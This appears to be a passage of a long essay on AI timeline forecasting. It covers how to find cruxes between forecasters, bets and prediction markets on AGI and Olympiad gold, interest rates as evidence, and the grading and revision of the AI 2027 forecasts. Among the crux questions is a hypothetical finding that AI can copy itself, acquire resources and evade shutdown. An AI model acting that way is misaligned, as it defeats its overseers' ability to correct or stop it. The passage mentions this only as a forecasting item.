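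We can use the same numbers to work out how much of the 50-point gap comes from A and B disagreeing about whether the crux will happen. If A persuaded B that the crux was 50% likely, B's forecast would rise to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. If B persuaded A that it was 20% likely, A's would fall to 45%. Settling that disagreement would therefore close between 7.5 and 15 points of the gap. B would give AGI only a 30% chance even if the crux happened, so A should spend the next call asking what B thinks would still be missing.

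A better crux would be an event that both would interpret the same way. Suppose both would forecast 90% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, but A thinks the event is 65% likely and B thinks it is 6% likely. Their current forecasts are still about 60% and 10%, but they would agree once they learned whether the event had happened.

The institute measured changes on a logarithmic scale, on the grounds that going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. If a person's probability moves from p to q, the size of the change is

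q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

The value of information is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Dividing it by the value of learning for certain whether the milestone will arrive, which is −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), gives a percentage. The crux in the table scores about 20% for A and 14% for B.

The choice of scale can also affect whether a gap seems to widen. If the crux happens, the gap between A's and B's forecasts of AGI will grow in percentage points but shrink very slightly in odds, with A's odds going from 13.5 times B's to 13.2 times. Forecasters should decide which measure they care about before they learn whether the crux happened.

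### Which cruxes did best

The real cruxes were much weaker than A and B's. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The table shows each group's median score for some of the questions, as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

| By 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
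|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
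| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year since 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Individuals often had a better crux than these medians suggest. The median score for participants' best questions was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

Answering the question about METR was expected to narrow the disagreement most. Concerned participants thought such a finding 25% likely, and sceptics thought it 1% likely. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and such a finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if there was no such finding by 2030. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

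Dramatic events scored badly if people thought them very unlikely. The median sceptic's forecast would have moved to 1.3% if AI had caused two deadly disasters, the second worse than the first, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so it scored 0.01%.

Each side's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The researchers favor the explanation that participants would assume their peers had learned something important. Deferring to peers this way is reasonable, but it doesn't help two forecasters find out what they disagree about. If forecaster A would move to a later date only when Kokotajlo does, A should ask what would change Kokotajlo's mind and use that as the crux.

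Some popular topics in AI forecasting turned out to be poor cruxes for risk. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has since solved several famous open problems, but a "yes" on this question would have left the median concerned participant's risk estimate at 20%, compared with about 24% for a "no", and would hardly have changed the median sceptic's. The same question could be a much better crux for timelines, where the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

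These rankings are rough because each side had only eleven people, and they spent no more than ten minutes on most questions. The researchers also didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once, which might change their views more than any single one.

Two people can also imagine different events when they read the same crux. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, someone who fears AI may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically counts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found several of the study's question definitions confusing, and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than those listed beside it. An arbiter can reduce the confusion by describing the least impressive event that would count as a "yes" before anyone gives a number.

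The arbiter should check the arithmetic too. The institute asked people for their forecasts if a crux happened, and calculated their forecasts if it didn't. For B, the calculated forecast is (10% − 20% × 30%) ÷ 80% = 5%. If B had said that the crux was 40% likely, the same calculation would give a negative probability, so at least one of B's numbers would have to change.

Forecasters who can't think of cruxes can take them from existing research. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions designed to be informative about AI risk. Forecasters would still need to choose the questions relevant to timelines.

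### What the two sides expected about dates

Both groups in the 2023 study expected "powerful AI" by 2100, defined as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But 2100 is too distant to reveal a disagreement about timelines, because two people with medians of 2035 and 2075 could both give 90% for 2100.

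A second question asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that people would remain necessary for a long tail of tasks. The researchers still list the long gap that sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI dominance as something to investigate.

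The groups were closer on harm over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, puts more emphasis on this narrower gap. It reports two studies in which neither side changed its long-term risk estimates, but the differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond. It also stresses that participants had recorded which events by 2030 would sway them.

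This later reading makes the dispute look more like one about timing, which is partly right. However, the thousand-year question also covered outcomes much less extreme than extinction, so some of the agreement may come from the broader definition. The sceptics may also have meant a slower process than the concerned group did, not just a later one. The groups seem to disagree more about what happens after powerful AI arrives than about when it will arrive, as the survey after the XPT also suggested.

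A forecaster testing a timeline should therefore ask for several dates. Forecasters could disagree by different amounts on "AGI by 2030", "AI does most remote work" and "AI determines what happens in the future", and the largest disagreement shows where to look for cruxes.

### Debates without an arbiter

Most exchanges between opponents are less formal. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano held long written conversations about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected very fast change with visible economic effects along the way, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump with less warning. They had trouble finding near-term events on which they clearly disagreed, though they eventually bet on how AI would perform at the Mathematical Olympiad. The conversations showed readers far more of each man's reasoning than a table of probabilities would have, but an arbiter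 might have helped the two men find a testable question sooner.

In 2025 several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The two camps agreed, among other things, that strong AGI might not arrive this decade and that it would not be a normal technology if it did arrive soon. Both could accept the second point because it is conditional, and they can still disagree about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon. A list of agreed points is a good way to start an adversarial collaboration because it saves the participants from debating things they both believe, though they would still have to put numbers on the points they dispute.

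An outsider can also analyse a debate afterwards. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this for arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorts each side's premises into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. But an outsider can't ask the speakers whether the summary is fair or what would change their minds.

### Does it matter if nobody changes their mind?

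Many careful people spent two months talking in the 2023 study and ended up roughly where they had started. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if a long argument for AI risk can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. The commenter also thought the side concerned about AI risk had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

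This is somewhat persuasive, particularly because the sceptics put in more hours. But their track records came mostly from short-range questions about world events, so their refusal to change their minds is weaker evidence about AI than it would be about an election.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also produce limited changes of mind. Of the 29 scholars who answered a survey by Isch and colleagues, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed enough. These figures probably overstate how well such projects go, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished one. Still, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

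This is partly because a reasonable person shouldn't expect to change their estimate much. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. Similarly, B can't think they have more than a 20% chance of ever reaching 50% on AGI by 2030. An arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone completely change their mind, but thought the results hadn't justified it because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

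Mellers and colleagues argued that people should judge adversarial collaborations by whether they produce surprising results, insights and testable hypotheses. Finding the source of a disagreement is an achievement, but participants can claim to have done it after almost any conversation, so they should have to show which cruxes they agreed on, what numbers each gave, and how many points of the gap between their forecasts those cruxes account for.

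By this standard, the 2023 study did moderately well. It showed that misunderstanding was unlikely to explain the disagreement, found that no single near-term question accounted for much of the gap, and revealed a 405-year difference that wasn't visible in answers to the original question. It didn't find a crux that would resolve the disagreement by 2030, and there may not be one.

A and B could do better by choosing a narrower question that resolves sooner. If they finish at 60% and 10%, but with a crux that would move B to 30%, readers know what evidence B is waiting for. The arbiter should schedule another meeting for after the answer is known, and bring the notes on how each of them promised to respond.

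## Turning a disagreement into a bet or a market

If A and B still give different probabilities after talking, they can bet on the outcome. Either could lose money over a vague milestone, so they have to agree on the wording first, and afterwards anyone can look up who won. Betting on a distant date is harder, because the winner has to wait years for the money and may not expect to need it by then.

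### How to write a bet

1. State the event, the deadline and the source that will show whether the event happened. Describe two or three borderline cases and how each would count.
2. Name a judge, and someone to replace the judge.
3. Each person privately writes down a probability. They then set the odds somewhere between the two.
4. Agree when each person pays, whether the sum rises with inflation, and who inherits the bet if one of them dies.
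5. Decide what happens if the wording fails, for example because a benchmark shuts down. The simplest rule is to return the stakes. Alternatively, the judge can estimate how likely it is that the event happened in the intended sense, and split the money in that proportion.
6. Each person writes down how a win or a loss would change their timeline forecast.

A still gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, and B gives it 10%. If they set the price halfway, at 35%, A puts up $35, B puts up $65, and the winner takes the $100. A expects to gain 0.6 × $65 − 0.4 × $35 = $25, and B expects to gain 0.9 × $35 − 0.1 × $65 = $25. Both would also have accepted any price between 10% and 60%, so the bet shows only that A's probability is above 35% and B's is below it. They should publish their probabilities along with the stakes.

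Even friendly bettors can argue about the terms. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that within three years AI image generators would be able to put the right objects in the right places. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander declared victory for the second time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* reports that his opponent, Vitor, conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to get around a model's limitations and had claimed victory too early the first time. A judge could have ruled on the changed terms before Alexander announced anything.

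Some bettors trust each other enough to do without a neutral judge. The economist Bryan Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky about whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Under the terms given in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if it is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan" that a drastic change, such as a fourfold rise in world output, has happened. The terms refer to real output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so a flaw in the official statistics wouldn't decide the bet.

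### Betting with someone who expects the world to end

Someone who thinks AI will kill everybody can't collect if they are right, so an ordinary bet is worthless to them. Caplan (2017) solved this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which cover most of the ways such a bet could go wrong. The world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, and neither bettor can argue that it ended but an AI is hiding the fact. The debt passes to their heirs. If the inflation index becomes unreliable, the two will choose another or ask a third party.

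In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced a second bet with the same deadline, this time with Greg Colbourn. The last row of the table is based on an assumed return of 2% a year above inflation.

| | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colbourn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received at the start | $100 | $250 |
| Owed in 2030 if people survive, before inflation | $200 | $500 |
| Equivalent real interest rate | 5.5% a year | about 19% a year or more |
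| Chance of catastrophe at which the bet breaks even | 35% | about 46% |

For example, $100 invested in 2017 at 2% above inflation would grow to about $129 by 2030. So Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of having to pay $200 is below 129 ÷ 200, or about 65%.

The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe above 35%. The terms required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to save the world by exploiting Caplan's perfect betting record, which is at least partly a joke. More seriously, the bet works like a loan. Someone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to borrow there, whatever they believe about AI, and someone who can't might accept Caplan's money just because it is cheap. Caplan sees the first bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

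In the comments on the AI Futures Project's forum post of *AI 2027*, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The reader answered this objection by arguing that people who expect doom should borrow from banks until another loan is no longer worthwhile, then take the bet as well. This is right in principle, but few people borrow that much. Caplan has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years.

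Colbourn seems to have also wanted publicity. He had already made a €10,000 bet with a different sceptic, who paid the money to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* thought Colbourn could have got much better odds. Colbourn replied that a small bet wouldn't have had the same impact, and that he had offered to go up to $250,000. Someone who bets for publicity still shows that they are serious, but we can't infer much from the odds about how likely they think the outcome is.

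Both of Caplan's bets are still open, and neither settles a dispute about timelines, because Caplan wins if AGI arrives in 2027 and nobody dies. But a timeline bet can be set up the same way, with the person who expects AGI later paying first.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

After their long debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky made a bet with no money at stake. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

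They staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84) = about 0.13 bits, which raises his relative weight by a factor of 1.1.

A commenter translated this into a bet in which both men start with 1,000 units and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. A gold medal would then leave Yudkowsky with twice as much as Christiano. Another commenter thought doubling someone's weight was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that observers needn't follow the formula. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%, because Yudkowsky could have earned more by naming a higher number and never did.

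In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its model's answers by the same criteria as the students'. Christiano had promised to concede if there was a credible announcement of this kind, so Yudkowsky won the bit. The experts in the XPT had given gold about the same probability as Christiano had.

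Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the result wasn't entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it.

The set of problems also made the outcome less informative than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the US team. Since 2000, only one other year had five problems rated 25 or less, and only two other problems had reached the sixth problem's rating of 50. AI could already solve problems as hard as the first five, so observers might have learned much more about the new models' abilities from a more typical set. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, when he described gold medals as a noisy measure for machines. He later admitted that his probability had moved a lot in one week only from looking at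 old problems and medal thresholds. To that extent, the bet tested his knowledge of the Olympiad more than his knowledge of AI.

The bet was still useful for timelines because Christiano had written down in advance how the result would change his forecasts, which readers couldn't have worked out from the stakes. A win for AI would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. If AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, as happened, he would update less in the same direction.

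The wording of the bet also caused trouble. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, but Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. More than three years later, Christiano wrote over a page of rules in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the bet. The rules covered time limits, partial credit and companies that try a hundred systems and report only the best. He would have given about 10% instead of 8% if AI companies had until the end of the year to attempt the problems. The models succeeded within days of the contest, so the difference in deadlines didn't matter.

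Betting on several events at once makes the result depend less on luck. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI progress would be slow. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, the list of events included Olympiad gold, high scores on several benchmarks, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They would win if no more than one of the listed events happened by the end of 2025, so one odd set of Olympiad problems couldn't have decided the bet by itself.

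### The open offer from the *AI 2027* authors

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, it invited anyone who disagreed with a forecast to propose a bet, as its *About Us* page explains. Many people did. In the weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project confirmed two:

- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The software executive Guillermo Rauch will judge.
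- Jan Kulveit bet that, as of April 2028, *AI 2027* will have proved less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. The judges will come from a list that includes Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the three best AI systems at the time.

Neither bet's deadline has passed. Kulveit's odds make sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure of winning (800 ÷ 900). Basch's even odds show only that he thought the milestone less than 50% likely.

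The authors' forecasts now favour their side of Basch's bet, since everyone who wrote the November 2026 update expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. But those forecasts are conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, and the bet's published terms don't include that condition. If governments halted AI development next year, Basch would probably win even if the authors had been right about everything else. Bettors whose forecasts depend on a condition should write it into the bet and return the stakes if it fails.

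Most of the other proposals depended on whether AI would start to improve itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. The authors didn't want to bet on that repeatedly, so they asked for bets on other events, or on what would happen if there were such an explosion. Twenty bets on one event would make the authors look very right or very wrong, but provide little more evidence than one bet. Conditional bets are more informative if the condition comes true. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely could still bet on whether, if one happened, the government would take over the leading AI company.

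### Why markets struggle with distant dates

Prediction markets let strangers make such bets with each other. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents roughly corresponds to a 40% probability. If the price is wrong, better-informed traders can profit by buying or selling until it is right.

This correction works poorly for distant events. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI exists by then, a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. A trader who thinks AGI is 50% likely expects either contract to pay 50 cents on average. Since 31 cents invested today would also grow to 50 cents (0.50 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.31), they will pay at most 31 cents for either. "No" costs $1 minus the price of "yes", so they will buy "yes" only when its price is below 31 cents and "no" only when the price of "yes" is above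 69 cents. Between those prices, they have no reason to trade.

| Years until payment | Prices that this trader leaves alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 52 cents |
| 3 | 43 to 57 cents |
| 5 | 39 to 61 cents |
| 10 | 31 to 69 cents |
| 20 | 19 to 81 cents |

A large disagreement may not lead to any trade. With ten years to wait, even someone certain of the outcome will pay only 61 cents. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance will pay up to 43 cents for "yes", while someone who gives it 30% will buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than 57 cents, so no price would lead both to trade.

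One commenter on the Olympiad bet thought Manifold's price was clearly too high and bet it down from 58% to 40%, but complained that this would lock up money for years. Another replied that such markets weren't worth investing in when others paid out sooner. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold user who noticed that prices rarely get close to 100%, even when the outcome is certain. The user borrowed a lot of play money to exploit this, lost it, and then tried to get a Canadian election market resolved wrongly to pay off the debt.

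Paying interest on the stakes solves much of the problem. If the platform invested each pair of stakes at 4% and gave the winner the proceeds, the 50% trader's ten-year range would shrink from 31–69 cents to 45–55 cents. A private bet can avoid the problem completely if both sides trust each other to pay at the end.

But interest can't make up for payouts that lose their value. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone either rich or dead has little use for $1 after it arrives. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but values a dollar in a world with AGI only a fifth as much as a dollar in a world without it. For this trader, "yes" is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and "no" is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Ignoring interest, their fair price for "yes" is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 cents. If most traders thought this way, anyone who read the price as a probability would badly underestimate how likely they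 believed AGI to be.

Christiano ran into the same difficulty when he tried to design a bet on economic growth. He was willing to give a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won only if the world ended first, so they would have had to settle the bet just before that, using fairly arbitrary criteria.

### One Olympiad, several answers

Wording matters as much in a market as in a private bet, and traders can't call each other to clarify it. Several markets on the 2025 Math Olympiad show how far the answers can diverge. Manifold, where people trade with play money, also had a narrower question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025). People could bet real money on Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* or on Polymarket, and Struct lists the Polymarket trades under *AI wins Math Olympiad in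 2025*.

| Market | What "yes" required | Price or result |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, by the end of 2025 | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges that an AI has succeeded | 45% in July 2025, then 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Some outsiders can use the winning AI | Resolved "no" on 29 July 2025 |
| Polymarket | Either of two AI mathematics prizes shows that an AI has won its challenge | "No" at 99.9 cents in the last trades listed |

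Kalshi's rules similarly relied on the committee behind one of those prizes and the sponsor of the other. Traders put about $1 million into the question on Polymarket, and the final price suggests they were nearly certain that no AI had won gold, even though two had reached the gold standard months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the prizes had their own requirements. In 2021, Yudkowsky noticed that one of the prizes required open-source AI, and warned that this could produce a "no" even if the capability existed.

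Polymarket opened a new market for 2026 with the same two sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* showed "yes" trading at 82 cents in June. The same wording had been worth a tenth of a cent the year before, which is hard to explain unless traders expected the organisers to change their approach or hadn't read the rules. The market had attracted only 99 traders and $6,000, and had about $1,600 available to trade against, so someone who understood the rules could have made very little from correcting the price.

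When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token can end up deciding it. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes these holders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom. Later that year, traders bet $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch in the United States by the end of December. The company quietly let in a few testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). A contract that just says "AGI" has little chance of resolving without a dispute, since traders couldn't agree even on whether a website had launched.

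Metaculus avoids such vagueness by using tests. Its best-known AGI question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A single system has to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on one benchmark of exam questions and another of programming problems, and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. An AI could automate most office work before any robot could build the car, so someone who disagrees with the early-2026 median of about 2033 should first check whether they are disagreeing about robots. Metaculus forecasters win points instead of money, so they don't give up interest on staked money, but they still have to wait years for a score.

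Who trades in a market also matters. The Manifold market on the Olympiad bet began as a link in the LessWrong comments, so its traders probably shared much of the forum's information and outlook. A timeline author who cites such a price as outside confirmation may just be repeating the forum's own opinion.

### Markets against averaged forecasts

An organiser can combine people's forecasts without a market. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. They used the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, and randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one method or the other. Some of the poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams. Participants forecast 261 events over two seasons.

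Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the combined probability further from 50%, since averages tend to fall too close to it. The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long-running questions.

That last result is encouraging for timeline forecasts, which are always made near the start of a long question. But the long questions behind it ran for months, not decades. The market also used play money, so the result doesn't show how either method would compare with a large real-money market. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, so an organiser would have to weight people's forecasts by how well they predicted nearer events in AI. For a group of twenty, a poll is still the obvious choice, since a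 market that small would have few trades.

### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and its prices depend on what investors expect to happen decades from now. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used it to test short timelines in *AGI and the EMH*, which shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) is that prices already reflect what investors can know.

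In the standard economic model of saving, the real interest rate is roughly

impatience + θ × growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Expecting to be rich raises the growth term and expecting to be dead raises the extinction term, so rates should rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly. Chow and colleagues supported the first half of this with data from many countries, where faster expected growth goes with higher real rates. When they published in January 2023, long-term US government bonds paid only about 1.5% above inflation, so they concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

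Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI will make people ten times richer in ten years than they would otherwise be. If θ is 1, a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to them once they were that much richer. A dollar promised in ten years is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% of what it would be without AI, which raises the ten-year interest rate by about two percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about six. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors weren't expecting AGI within ten years. They are weaker evidence that investors put the chance below 20%, because ageing populations, central banks and government borrowing can all move rates by two points.

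Matthew Barnett objected that investors excited about AI might save more instead. This is plausible, because if AI takes over most work, income will go to whoever owns capital, so people may want to own as much as possible beforehand. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Either investors took the news as a sign that extreme outcomes were less likely, or the simple model leaves out something important.

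Believers also can't easily correct the price. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 can bet on higher rates, but will profit before then only if other investors come to agree. If they agree only when AGI arrives, the profit may no longer matter, as with a distant AGI contract. Chow and colleagues could answer that believers can borrow and spend now, but few can borrow enough to move the world's bond markets.

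The essay's reasoning also depends on investors being well informed about AI. They had plenty of reason to be, but the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia rose about tenfold in the three years after the essay appeared, so they had greatly underestimated at least the commercial boom. Investors may be missing something now, but a forecaster with a short timeline should be able to explain what it is.

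### Reasons or only numbers

A market price doesn't include the reasoning behind it. A trader who knows something valuable has a motive to keep quiet until they have finished buying, though afterwards they gain from telling everyone. People do explain their reasoning in long comment threads under some Manifold markets, but they don't have to, and a reader can't tell which arguments moved the price.

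A private bet can bring out the reasons behind a disagreement if the two people write them down when they agree on the terms. Winning alone isn't enough to change people's minds. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong user reports that Michael Vassar, who had taken the other side, asked how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". Nobody can make a crowd update, but Christiano's note about 2040 shows how to get one opponent to do so. If Vassar had stated in advance what an AI gold medal would imply about AGI, readers could have compared that with what he believed after the contest.

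Unaccepted offers can also be useful. *AI 2027* drew many proposals, each naming an event, a date and odds, but only two bets were confirmed in the first weeks. An author could publish the whole list, with a sentence from each proposer on why they think the forecast is wrong. Readers would then see which predictions people were willing to bet against, even when the two sides never agreed on terms.

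## Grading the forecast and publishing revisions

Nobody learns much from a bet on AGI by 2035 until it pays out. A forecaster can find out sooner whether the date is going wrong by publishing what the forecast implies for the next year or two and grading those predictions:

1. Write 10 to 20 predictions, each with a date, a number and the source that will settle it.
2. Fix the rule for combining the results, including how much weight each kind of prediction gets.
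3. State how the results will move the final date.
4. Have someone else grade every prediction, including any that now seem badly chosen.
5. Publish the grades and the new forecast on a fixed schedule, next to the old forecast, with a reason for each change.

A forecaster who skips the third step can get every benchmark wrong and keep the same date.

### Turning grades into a date

*AI 2027* suits this kind of test because it describes progress month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and expresses each result as a percentage of the predicted pace. At 50%, progress takes twice as long as predicted.

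The scenario appeared in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding after 21 months, around the start of 2027, and becomes superintelligent after 33 months, by the end of that year. Dividing those times by the pace gives new dates. With the authors' preferred figure of about 65%, coding would take 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and superintelligence 51, giving December 2027 and July 2029. The authors then moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

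The dates depend heavily on how the grader combines the results:

| Method | Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Averaging categories, highest result | 66% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

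Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central. That is a sensible reason, but the choice of averaging method can move the forecast date for superintelligence by 18 months, so an author should make it before seeing any results.

### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project now aims to revise its forecasts every quarter. These are its medians for the Automated Coder:

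| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project gave its reasons for the change. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had stayed on the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Time horizons take 1.6 doublings to grow from one year to three, so at a steady four months per doubling, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. Readers can check the doubling time against METR's data, but they have to rely on Kokotajlo's judgment of how impressive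 the model was.

By August the team estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists what the scenario got wrong. The largest miss was public salience, a survey measure of how much people care about AI, which hadn't risen. AI had sped up software research much less than in the scenario. In a part of the scenario called "China Wakes Up", China merges its AI projects and makes acquiring chips a national priority, but neither had happened. The scenario's leading company can keep out cybercrime syndicates by mid-2026, which the team thought Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't do. But Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the scenario.

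In November the team revised its forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. A company with SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance, in November, of arriving before 2028.

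All three revisions moved the dates earlier. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, so a long run in one direction suggests the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Three in a row is weak evidence of this, since three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and in 2025 the team had moved its dates later.

### What self-grading leaves to the author

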